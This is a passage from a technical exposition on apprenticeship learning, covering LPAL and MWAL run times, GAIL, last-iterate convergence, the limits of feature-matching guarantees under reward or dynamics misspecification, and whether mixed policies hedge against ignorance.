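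At most |S| + k of these equalities come from the flow constraints and the feature inequalities. The rest must come from the constraints x(s,a) ≥ 0, so at least |S||A| + 1 − |S| − k of the visits are zero and at most |S| + k − 1 are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive visit, so there are at most k − 1 extra actions across the whole MDP, the same bound as before.

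With a single feature, the policy uses no extra actions, so it is deterministic. On a 64 by 64 grid with 64 features, it uses at most 63 extra actions across 4,096 states. The bound also holds if the policy never visits some states, because their flow constraints then reduce to 0 = 0 and drop out of the count.

The earlier example with four districts, whose probabilities are 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25, shows how a basic solution differs from a converted lottery. The courier has to go fast with probability 0.4 overall. Converting the lottery between "always fast" and "always quiet" gives a policy that randomizes in all four districts, while a basic solution randomizes in just one. For instance, the courier can always go fast in the most common district, go fast with probability 1/3 in the rarest, and always go quietly in the other two, which gives 9/25 + 1/25 = 0.4.

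Whether a designer gets such a policy depends on the solver. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and returns a basic solution. If several solutions are equally good, an interior-point method may return a blend of them, which randomizes in more states.

### The 2008 experiments

Syed and colleagues compared the algorithms' running times on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, with one feature per region. The expert was optimal for a randomly chosen reward, and the algorithms received its exact feature expectations. The table gives the average time over ten trials to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value on grids with 64 regions.

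| Grid | LPAL | MWAL with policy iteration | MWAL-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 1.5 s | 5.8 s | 47.0 s |
| 64 × 64 | 30.5 s | 85.3 s | 3,651.7 s |
| 256 × 256 | 588.6 s | 1,469.6 s | 29,988.9 s |

Policy iteration is a classic planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. MWAL-Dual does the same job as the version of MWAL that uses policy iteration, but takes 43 times as long on the 64 × 64 grid. Syed and colleagues suspect that the overhead of calling the linear programming solver in every round causes the slowdown. One could avoid that overhead by planning with policy iteration and then solving the flow constraints for each policy, because they are ordinary linear equations once the policy is fixed.

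According to the paper's abstract, LPAL is up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. With 64 regions on the 64 × 64 grid, it is less than three times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration. The large differences appear when there are many features. On a 48 × 48 grid, increasing the number of regions from 64 to 2,304 raised the time for MWAL with policy iteration from 35 to 1,402 seconds, but raised LPAL's only from 8.6 to 11.1 seconds. These times come from a desktop computer running Matlab in 2008. The 95% test uses the true reward, so it measures computing speed, but a real learner couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

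In the driving simulator, MWAL did better than LPAL with all three experts. The scores are average values over the 10,000 random weight vectors.

| Expert | Expert's score | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast": drives at top speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid": never collides | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road": never leaves the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

All the MWAL variants behaved identically in this test, including MWAL-Dual, which returns a single stochastic policy. Replacing the mixture with one stochastic policy therefore does not explain the gap between LPAL and MWAL.

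The gap comes from how the algorithms break ties. With the fast expert, v* is 0. A policy whose margins on speed, collisions and staying on the road are all 0 attains this value, and so does one with margins of 0, 1 and 1. LPAL's solver may return either, but the second is better under every reward that gives some weight to collisions or staying on the road.

The test scores each policy by its average value over 10,000 weight vectors, which is not part of LPAL's objective. Value is linear in the weights, so this average equals the value under the average weight vector. If the sampling treats the three features alike, the score ranks policies by the sum of their feature totals. The scores can't come from weights that sum to one, because the totals are at most 10, 5 and 5, which would limit the average to 6.67. Weights drawn separately between 0 and 1 would allow up to 10. The choice between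 these two ways of drawing weights affects the scale of the scores but not the ranking.

Syed and colleagues concluded that LPAL suits large problems and that MWAL is better when the expert may be far from optimal. But a designer can also fix LPAL by solving a second linear program that keeps every margin at v* or above and maximises the sum of the margins. In the fast expert's case, the car would stay at top speed and, as far as that speed allows, avoid collisions and stay on the road.

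### One neural network instead of a table

Both the conversion and LPAL need a number for every state-action pair, and a robot whose sensors return hundreds of continuous readings has far too many states for either method. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't solve this, because it doesn't average how often their policies visit each state-action pair.

In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) train one network that represents a stochastic policy. They use costs instead of rewards, but the game is the same. Each iteration runs the current policy, finds the allowed reward under which that policy trails the expert most, and changes the network's parameters slightly to improve the policy under that reward.

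These small steps avoid the planner's jumps. Suppose the courier's expert flips a coin between routes A and B, and the network takes A with probability 0.6. The courier falls 0.1 short of the expert on quietness, so the update lowers the probability of A. At 0.4, the courier falls short on speed, so the update raises it again. With small enough steps, the probability settles close to 1/2, whereas a planner would return only A or only B.

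Optimizing a policy network's parameters directly gives a weaker guarantee. The game is a linear program when the unknowns are visit frequencies, but it can have poor local optima when they are network parameters. Ho and colleagues guarantee convergence only to a local optimum. They trained networks this way on control problems with more than 600 continuous observation features.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) also dropped the fixed features. They cited the 2008 theorem to justify switching between policies and occupancy measures, and aimed to match the expert's occupancy measure. Matching it exactly would be a mistake with limited data, because demonstrations in a large environment miss most state-action pairs and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever visiting those pairs.

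Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses as its adversary a classifier network that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the learner or the expert. The learner's reward is high where its behaviour looks like the expert's. The algorithm alternates small updates to the classifier and the policy network, and it keeps only the current policy, without averaging. The 2008 theorem guarantees that one stochastic policy can do as well as any mixture, but not that these updates will find it.

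Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with single-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's games as baselines. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder physics tasks. Both baselines did well on classic tasks such as balancing a pole, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker. Ho and Ermon's general explanation is that a few fixed features often can't describe the expert's behaviour. The single-network training may also have contributed, since it can get stuck in a poor local optimum, so the test doesn't show how well the original mixtures would have done.

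### When the latest policy is good by itself

Keeping only the current network is safe if the policies converge. In the theory of learning in games, the strategies of one round are called an iterate. Average-iterate convergence means that the average of the strategies over all rounds approaches the solution, while last-iterate convergence means that the current strategies do. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) also distinguishes random-iterate convergence, which means that the strategies of a randomly chosen round are good on average.

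A uniform mixture draws a round at random, but its guarantee applies to the average over the rounds before the draw, not to the policy drawn. In MWAL's ten rounds for the courier, the average reached the game value, but neither the last route nor a randomly chosen one performed well by itself.

Small steps don't always solve this. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights, a common variant, adjusts each update by predicting that the next round will resemble the last one. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), its average approaches the solution at a rate of (log d)/T, where d is the number of actions and T the number of rounds, but its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. The paper gives a general method for turning average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence, and the resulting algorithm's last iterate achieves the same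 (log d)/T rate. The main idea is to keep the original learner running in the background and play the running average of its strategies, so that the average is itself the current strategy.

The rate assumes that each player sees how all of its actions would have done. *The Harder Path* (2026) shows that when players see only the payoff of the action they took and learn independently of each other, the average's error can shrink like 1/T^(1/2), but the last iterate's can't shrink faster than 1/T^(1/4). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds for the average and at least 10,000 times as many for the last iterate. The courier example shows why the last iterate is slower. When the reward weights are exactly even, routes A and B have the same payoff, so the learner can't tell from its payoffs how to divide its probability between them.

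Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, assumes that each player also sees the opponent's action. The last iterate's error then shrinks like √(d/t) after t rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this dependence on d and t. Each phase of Zhang's method halves the error bound and keeps every strategy nearly as good as the one that started the phase. Assuming observed actions brings the setting closer to apprenticeship learning, where a single program usually controls both the policy and the reward weights and can observe both.

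These results concern games with a payoff matrix. If every row were a deterministic policy, the last iterate would again be a mixture of policies. To end with a single stochastic policy, an algorithm would have to work directly with action probabilities or visit frequencies.

In either case, a convergent last iterate is generally still random. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a convergent sequence of them eventually repeats one policy forever. If the margins of the policies in the sequence approach v*, that repeated policy must attain v*. When no deterministic policy attains v*, as for the courier with the coin-flipping expert, the last iterate can reach the game value only by randomizing. The courier's probabilities approach 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C.

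### What recent imitation algorithms return

Recent theory for adversarial imitation, the family that includes GAIL, still relies on mixtures of policies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents an algorithm that, in each round, updates an adversarial reward, estimates the environment's transition probabilities from past runs, and plans under the most favourable model that still fits the data. The algorithm returns the uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the theorem covers only that mixture. In general the number of rounds, and so of policies to store, grows like 1/ε², as it does for MWAL.

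Li and colleagues also tested a neural network version on three simulated walking tasks, using 64 expert demonstrations for each. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, it scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert and 1,614 for GAIL. Ho and Ermon had reported expert-level performance for GAIL on their own humanoid task, so these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. The scores are averages over three training runs under one known reward and don't test the worst-case guarantee.

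Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, also return a uniform mixture and specify that the program draws one policy at the start of each evaluation episode. The policies in this mixture are stochastic because the algorithm penalises each one for differing from a reference policy. It also penalises the adversary for using large rewards. With both penalties fixed, the error shrinks like 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. This error includes the penalties, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the rate doesn't directly apply to the unpenalised gap between the learner and the expert.

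If the state space is small enough for a table, the 2008 conversion also works for this mixture and never makes the result worse. Ho and Ermon proved that the entropy of a policy's actions is a concave function of its occupancy measure, so the converted policy is at least as random as the policies in the mixture are on average. For example, "always A" and "always B" have no entropy, but the daily coin flip that replaces them has the most possible with two routes. Zhou and colleagues' policy penalty is minus the entropy plus a term that is linear in the visits. The converted policy therefore earns the same reward with no larger a penalty, so the bound still holds. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps, so the conversion has to treat each step separately.

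When the policies are neural networks, one can approximate the conversion by running the mixture many times, recording the states and actions, and training a single network to predict the action from the state, with each record from step t weighted by γ^t. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted probabilities approach the conversion formula, x̂(s,a)/Σ_b x̂(s,b). In the example with s0 and s1, the records from s1 contain only action a, so the network learns to play a there.

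A simpler option is to keep the best policy from any round. When the signs of the weights are known, the program can compute each policy's smallest margin over the expert without knowing the true reward, then choose the policy for which that margin is largest. This works well if the policies are stochastic and one of them happens to be close to the solution. It fails when the planner returns deterministic policies, as in the courier example, where all ten routes are equally good in the worst case.

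Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict recorded actions, and is usually used to copy an expert directly. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses it in games between several players and returns one stochastic policy per player, with no mixture. Behavioural cloning is weak in states that are missing from the records. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a game with three states, one of which the experts never enter. An opponent can steer the cloned player into that state and exploit it there, however many demonstrations the player was trained on. A network that replaces a mixture has the same weakness in states the mixture never visits. But the program still has the original policies, so it can run them from those states too and add the results to the training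 data.

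## Which errors about the reward the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects a designer who lists the right features but doesn't know how much each one matters. If ψ is the mixed policy that the multiplicative-weights algorithm MWAL returns, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

for every allowed choice of reward weights. Since v* is never negative, a wrong trade-off among the listed features cannot make expected performance fall more than ε below the expert's.

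A designer who guesses the weights has no such guarantee. Suppose the courier's expert flips a coin between routes A and B, and the designer guesses the weights (0.7, 0.3) when the true ones are (0.3, 0.7). The planner returns route A, which is worth 0.3 under the true weights, while the expert's policy and the even mixture of A and B are each worth 0.5.

### Weights that are not the true reward

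The algorithms compute reward weights along the way. Abbeel and Ng warn against reading these as the expert's goals, because their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. Paul Christiano, in his Arbital post on apprenticeship learning and mimicry, prefers to call the learned reward a classifier, meaning a rule that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. He considers "reward" reasonable too, since the classifier should eventually converge towards a reward for successful, human-like performance.

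In the projection method's run on the courier, when the expert always took route C, with features (0.4, 0.4), the second set of weights was (−0.1, −0.1). These weights work as a classifier because they correctly show that the expert had less speed and less quietness than the mixture of A and B, and they led the learner to route C, as intended. Read as a reward, however, they describe a customer who dislikes both features, so a designer who reused them in another town would get the slowest and noisiest route available.

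Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's actions follow from the reward, such as that they are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be tolerable under many such models. MWAL's guarantee needs no behavioural model because it only compares the learner's feature totals with the expert's.

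### What the tolerance contains

Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for five sources of error, which add up to the tolerance:

ε = 3ε′ + 2ε_H + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

The table gives an example with γ = 0.9, where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

| Source of error | Size | Added to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many demonstrations and rounds | ε′ = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Truncated demonstrations | ε_H = 0.1 | 0.2 |
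| Imperfect planning | ε_P = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Imperfect evaluation | ε_F = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Representation error | ε_R = 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

For ten features, ε′ = 0.5 corresponds to the 4,794 demonstrations and 4,145 rounds calculated earlier. Truncation causes error because the feature totals cover an infinite horizon, while a demonstration stops after H steps. The theorem requires H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), which is 47 steps here. The planning error ε_P is how far each round's policy may fall short of the optimum for that round's reward, and the evaluation error ε_F is how far off that policy's computed feature expectations may be.

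The representation error ε_R is the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the closest reward that the features can express with allowed weights. If this gap is at most 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy's true value differs from its value under the closest expressible reward by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The learner's value under that reward may be 1 too high and the expert's 1 too low, so the loss relative to the expert that the guarantee permits grows by 2.

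More demonstrations, longer runs and more computation shrink every other term but leave the representation error unchanged. The designer can't measure this error, since that would require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation because the loss is at most proportional to the largest per-state error. However, the multiplier, 2/(1 − γ), is large. It is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. In both cases, an error of 0.1 per step can add a loss of up to 20% of the scale of values.

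The actual loss can be much smaller. Write e(s) for the part of the true reward that the features miss in state s, and x(s) for a policy's expected discounted visits to s. The missing part changes the comparison with the expert by

Σ_s e(s) [x_ψ(s) − x_E(s)].

An error in states that the learner and the expert visit equally often therefore does not add to the loss. The loss reaches the full 2 only if the learner is always in states where the feature-based reward is 0.1 too high and the expert is always in states where it is 0.1 too low.

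### A missing harm and a wrong sign

Suppose route A crosses a garden, and the customer counts the damage from each crossing as −1. No feature records this damage. The customer otherwise cares equally about speed and quietness. The expert knows about the garden and always takes route C.

| Route | Value from the listed features | Damage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
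| C (the expert's) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With known signs, the learner draws A and B with equal probability and appears to beat the expert by 0.1. Its true value is 0, which is 0.4 less than the expert's. The theorem still holds because the representation error of 0.5 raises the permitted loss by 1, but such a wide tolerance is of little use.

Matching the expert's features would have kept this learner on route C, but only because no other policy in the example happens to have the features (0.4, 0.4). If another route were as fast and quiet as C but crossed the garden, feature matching would not favor C over it.

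A wrong sign can mislead the learner even when every relevant feature is on the list. Suppose a delivery robot can greet people on its way, and the designer records greetings as good although the customer finds them annoying. The expert scores 0.5 on speed and 0.1 on greetings, and the only alternative scores 0.6 and 1. The alternative scores higher by 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on greetings, so the learner chooses it, and the game value is the smaller margin, 0.1. But with true weights of 0.5 on speed and −0.5 on greetings, the expert's behaviour is worth 0.2 and the learner's −0.2.

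In the theorem, the wrong sign is also a representation error, here of 0.8, because the allowed weights can't be negative. Adding a negated copy of the greeting feature would have prevented the loss, because the learner would then have had to match the expert's greetings.

### An expert who does badly

The guarantee is relative to the expert, so it can hold exactly even when the customer gets a poor result. Suppose the courier's expert always takes a detour with features (0.2, 0.2). A learner that treats the signs of both reward weights as unknown has to match these totals. If the customer likes speed and quietness equally, the learner's policy is worth 0.2, although the mixture of A and B would be worth 0.5. Christiano observes that feature matching reproduces every quirk of the expert that a linear function of the features can detect. If the designer knows both signs, the learner draws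 A and B evenly and the game value is 0.3.

Junca and Leiva tested a different remedy, in which the designer adds a guess at the whole cost function. Their example is a shop that stocks up to 15 units of a product. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding one costs 0.5 and selling one brings in 15. The expert behaved as if ordering a unit cost 5 and holding one cost 8, so it kept too little stock. The designer guessed 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for selling. The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

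This worked because the designer's guess at the holding cost was much closer to the truth than the expert's belief. In a separate test with an optimal expert, Junca and Leiva added errors of up to 100% to the guess, and the learned costs moved further from the true ones as the errors grew. The guess can compensate for a bad expert, but relying on it brings back some of the risk of writing a reward by hand.

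### Planning with the wrong dynamics

The worst case covers the reward weights but not the transition probabilities, which MWAL's main theorem assumes are known. Suppose the designer uses a map to compute the courier's even mixture of A and B, with an expert who always takes C. Based on the map, the mixture is 0.1 ahead of the expert on both features. If roadworks then reduce route A's speed from 1 to 0.2, the mixture's actual features become (0.1, 0.5), which puts it 0.3 behind the expert on speed.

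In longer tasks, small errors in the model accumulate. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of predicting the wrong next state at every step. After t steps, the probability that the real run has departed from the modelled one is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and from then on the rewards can differ by up to 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted difference can total about 1.65.

This difference can count twice. Even the expert's own policy may earn 1.65 less in the model than it really did, so the computed game value can be as low as −1.65. The learner may then earn 1.65 less in reality than the model predicts. The guarantee therefore permits a total loss of 3.3 on a scale of 10, which is more than a representation error of 0.1 adds.

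*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for a method that rewards randomness, and shows that the bound is tight. It also applies to a learner that builds a simulator of the expert's environment and then matches the expert inside it.

### Choosing the features

The designer of the garden example could add a feature that is 1 if the courier damages nothing and 0 otherwise. Routes B and C score 1, and route A scores 0. The expert takes route C and scores 1, so any probability on A now makes the learner score below the expert on damage. With A excluded, any probability on B makes it score below the expert on speed. The learner has to take route C, which is worth 0.4 to the customer. The new feature prevents the damage but lowers v* from 0.1 to 0.

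An irrelevant feature would have had the same effect. If the designer had recorded whether each route passes a postbox, and only B and C passed one, the numbers would be identical, and the learner would give up the mixture of A and B even if there were no garden and the customer didn't care about postboxes. Each additional feature gives the adversary one more row of the game matrix to choose from, so v* may fall but can't rise. A longer list of features covers more rewards and pushes the learner towards copying the expert.

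In the extreme case where every state-action pair has its own feature, a learner that doesn't know the signs has to copy the expert's occupancy measure. Knowing the signs makes no difference, because every policy's visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a learner that visits every pair at least as often as the expert must visit each one exactly as often. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this result for GAIL. With unrestricted costs, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, with a bonus for randomness.

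In practice, the learner has only an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. A 64 by 64 grid with four actions has 16,384 state-action pairs, and 50 demonstrations of 100 steps cover at most 5,000 of them. Ho and Ermon rejected exact matching for this reason.

Matching noisy estimates can waste data even in small environments. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a problem with two states and two actions in which a learner that matches the estimated visits has a constant probability of losing about H/√N, where H is the number of steps in a run and N is the number of demonstrations. The existing algorithm Mimic-MD loses at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N, where |S| is the number of states. With H = 100 and N = 10,000, these figures are 1 and 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

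A rich class also makes some algorithms unusable. Junca and Leiva let every state-action pair have any cost between −1 and 1. Expressing every cost function in that class as a weighted average of fixed ones would take 2^(|S||A|) fixed functions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, MWAL would need about a trillion weights, one for each fixed function. Junca and Leiva instead adjust the costs directly.

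In Junca and Leiva's inventory problem, three functions, for ordering, holding and selling, are enough to describe the true cost. Restricting the search to these three made the learned costs settle faster, but with larger inventories the unrestricted search produced policies with lower true costs. Junca and Leiva suggest the unrestricted search adapts better to the algorithm's sampling errors. Both searches included the true cost, so the difference comes from the algorithm and doesn't bear on what the guarantee covers.

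### Matching moments

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe imitation in terms of moments, which are averages of chosen functions over a policy's behaviour. Feature expectations are one example. If the learner matches the expert on every function in a class that contains the true reward, the two perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues assume that the class also contains the negative of each of its functions. This is the case of unknown signs, so the game value is 0.

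An algorithm matches the moments only approximately, and how much the remaining error matters depends on what the algorithm compares. Let ε now be the remaining error per step in runs of H steps without discounting. The examples use ε = 0.001 and H = 100.

| What the algorithm compares | What it needs | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the learner's and the expert's runs | The environment or a simulator | 2εH | 0.2 |
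| Actions, in states the expert visited | Recorded demonstrations | 2εH² | 20 |
| Actions, in states the learner visits | The environment and an expert who answers questions | εhH | 0.5 for h = 5 |

Here h is the recovery time, roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from any single mistake. The algorithms that compare actions do so using the total reward that follows each one.

The example of a cliff shows why the losses differ so much. A learner that steps off at the start of a 100-step run stays at the bottom and loses 1 per step, so if it steps off with probability 0.1, its expected loss is 10. An algorithm that compares actions only in the expert's states measures an error of 0.1 at the first step and none afterwards, because the expert never visits the bottom. Its average error is therefore only 0.001. An algorithm that compares rewards along whole runs also counts the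 time at the bottom. For its average error to be 0.001, the probability of a fall must be about 0.001, which makes the expected loss about 0.1.

The games of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire compare rewards along whole runs, which explains their strong guarantee but makes the search harder. If each of four actions always leads to a new state, there are over a million different runs of ten steps. An algorithm that instead compares actions in given states makes only ten separate choices among four actions.

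Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, argues that a designer who doesn't know which measure of the difference between learner and expert is right can minimise the difference under the worst-case measure. The choice of which measures to consider still matters, as a simulated drone flight through a forest showed. The expert sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger, an algorithm that asks the expert what to do in states the learner reaches, learned the average of these actions and flew into the first tree. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm used measures of tree avoidance that ignored direction, and its drone got through.

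The learner must also be able to evaluate the functions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers an expert who knows something the learner can't observe. If the reward depends on that hidden fact, the learner can't compute the moments and can't solve the game directly. For example, an expert courier might know that a customer is asleep, while the learner sees only the route.

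### An expert the learner can't match

The proof that v* is never negative assumes that the learner can do at least as well as the expert under any fixed reward. A robot with a weaker body or poorer sensors than the expert may do worse. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures at an intersection. They call the resulting loss misspecification error, which more data or computing can't remove. They assume that the true reward lies in the chosen class, so their results don't cover rewards that depend on missing features.

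One algorithm from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues selects, from a finite list, the policy whose state-action visits are closest to the expert's. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in normalised visits. With unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm's loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance of any policy on the list. If that distance is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 3. The algorithm has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks. The paper also cites a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, any algorithm may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

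The practical algorithm therefore needs a condition on how much less the learner could improve its current policy, in the states the expert visits, than a learner that could take any action. Let ε_Π be the largest such shortfall over all policies and rewards in the chosen classes, and let H be the length of the task. With unlimited demonstrations, the shortfall adds at most Hε_Π to the loss of the mixture of policies from all rounds. If H is 100 and ε_Π is 0.05, it adds at most 5. The loss grows only in proportion to H as long as ε_Π doesn't grow with H.

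Learning from recorded demonstrations alone appears to be harder. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, in the worst case, efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better than an error proportional to H times the best achievable error. The paper leaves open whether interaction with the environment or the expert could avoid this factor.

When the learner can't match the expert, preparing for the worst-case reward can itself lead to poor behaviour. Christiano describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do. The adversary can then use the star to identify the human, and a learner that tries to collect stars may score very few points. Suppose the features are score and stars, both known to be good, and the human gets 1 on each.

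| Learner's policy | Score | Stars | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chase stars | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The game's solution is the policy that chases stars, which gives up 0.8 in score to gain 0.1 in stars. If only the score counts, the policy that plays for score would have matched the human. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best policy available to the learner by the same worst-case rule, so their target in this example would also be the star-chasing policy.

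Christiano proposes to fix this by changing the demonstration. The human inspects the learned classifier, sees that it relies on stars, and plays again for a high score without collecting stars. The learner can now match both features, and v* returns to 0. He expects this fix to be much harder in general, because a human may find it difficult to play in a way the learner can reproduce.

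## Average performance and the single draw

The guarantee for a mixed policy applies to its average reward, and that average includes the random draw that selects which policy to follow. Suppose the expert always takes route C, which is worth 0.4, and the customer cares only about speed. A courier using the even mixture of A and B earns 1 if the draw picks A and 0 if it picks B. The courier therefore beats the expert by the guaranteed margin of 0.1 on average, but a single draw either beats the expert by 0.6 or falls short by 0.4.

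Longer use doesn't average this out, because the learner keeps the policy it drew. If the courier delivers every day and the discount factor is 0.9, its total reward is 0 if it drew route B and 10 otherwise, while the expert's is 4.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but δ covers only the risk that the demonstrations misrepresent the expert. It does not limit the chance of drawing a policy that does worse than the expert. If no policy in a mixture can beat the expert by more than 0.6, a mixture that beats the expert by 0.1 on average can still have a chance of almost 5/6 of drawing a policy slightly worse than the expert, because a 1/6 chance of a 0.6 margin contributes 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 to the average.

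### Whether the reward can depend on the draw

In the game, the adversary knows the mixture's probabilities but not which policy the learner will draw. A stronger adversary would wait for the draw and then pick the weights. For a mixed policy ψ, the two worst cases are

reward fixed before the draw: min over w of Σᵢ ψ(i) w·μ(πᵢ)

reward picked after the draw: Σᵢ ψ(i) [min over w of w·μ(πᵢ)].

The table gives both for the courier, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

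| Policy | Reward fixed before the draw | Worst reward picked after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, evenly | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ranking reverses against the stronger adversary, which chooses the reward after the policy is drawn. A lottery over deterministic policies then never helps, because each policy has its own worst-case value and an average of these values can't exceed the largest, which is route C's 0.4.

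It doesn't matter whether the reward is chosen before or after the policy is drawn, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the draw. A customer who forms a preference next week, without knowing the courier's route, does no more harm than one whose preference is already settled. But a reward can depend on the draw even if nobody is trying to harm the courier. If residents grow tired of whichever road the courier uses, quietness will become more important after the courier draws the fast road.

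In apprenticeship learning, the customer's preferences are usually fixed but unknown. The first column then applies, and the mixture has an expected value of 0.5 whatever those preferences are.

A company with 1,000 couriers can get close to this average if each courier makes its own draw. If every customer cares only about speed, the fleet's average value has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016. If the company instead draws one policy for all the couriers, the fleet's average is either 1 or 0. Assigning route A to exactly half of the couriers, without a random draw, gives the same average when all customers want the same thing. When customers differ, a fixed assignment might match the fast couriers with the customers who want quiet. Random assignment protects against such a systematic mismatch.

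Even with a single, irreversible deployment, the reward is fixed before the draw, so the mixture's expected value is still 0.5. But the designer may care about more than the expectation. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when random decisions reduce risk. One measure they consider is conditional value-at-risk, which averages only a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst.

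For the customer who cares only about speed, the even mixture earns 0 in the worst half of its outcomes, while route C always earns 0.4. If the designer judges lotteries by their average reward over the worst half of outcomes, no lottery over the three routes has a better worst case than C. The even mixture scores higher than C only if the designer averages over more than the worst 5/6 of outcomes.

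A lottery can be riskier than each of the options it draws from. In an example by Delage and colleagues, one option loses 1 for certain, and the other loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Over the worst half of outcomes, the average loss is 1 for each option but 1.25 for a coin flip between them.

The second column applies when the opponent sees the drawn policy. Delage and colleagues point out that in games where a leader moves first, as in planning security patrols, the leader gains from randomizing when the follower can observe the probabilities but not the decision.

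A mixed policy draws only once, so an opponent who watches can quickly learn which policy was drawn. Suppose the courier delivers every day, and an opponent sets each day's weights after watching the previous days. The mixture earns 0.5 in expectation on the first day. After that, the opponent knows the route and sets weights that give the courier 0, so the expected discounted total is 0.5. A stochastic policy that flips a coin each morning earns 0.5 in expectation every day, for a discounted total of 5, and always taking C earns a total of 4. The original game has no such opponent because its weights never change, but a designer who expects one should use a policy that draws more than once.

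### Can a coin hedge against ignorance?

Decision theorists have argued about this question since Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people don't act as if they assigned probabilities to the unknown events. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, ran an experiment with a variant of his best-known example, which uses two urns. One urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The participant bets on white, green or yellow and wins if the ball drawn from the corresponding urn has that colour.

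The three bets have the same structure as the three routes. Green and yellow correspond to A and B, since each is excellent in one case and worthless in the other. White corresponds to C, since it has a 49% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains. No belief about the second urn makes white the best bet, because either green or yellow has at least a 50% chance of winning. But people who dislike unknown probabilities, a trait called ambiguity aversion, often choose white.

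Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same year by proposing a fair coin toss to choose between the two unknown colours, as Saito (2014) recounts in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. The bet then has a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, so there is no reason to pay extra for known odds. In the urn with 49 white balls, tossing the coin is strictly better than betting on white. The same argument supports mixing A and B.

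Saito writes that the field has widely accepted this argument, but he raises three objections to it:

- Raiffa evaluates the coin separately for each colour of ball. One can just as naturally evaluate it for each side of the coin, and after either heads or tails the bettor faces unknown odds again.
- In Ellsberg's questions, the experimenter had already fixed the colour, so the participant had nothing to randomize over.
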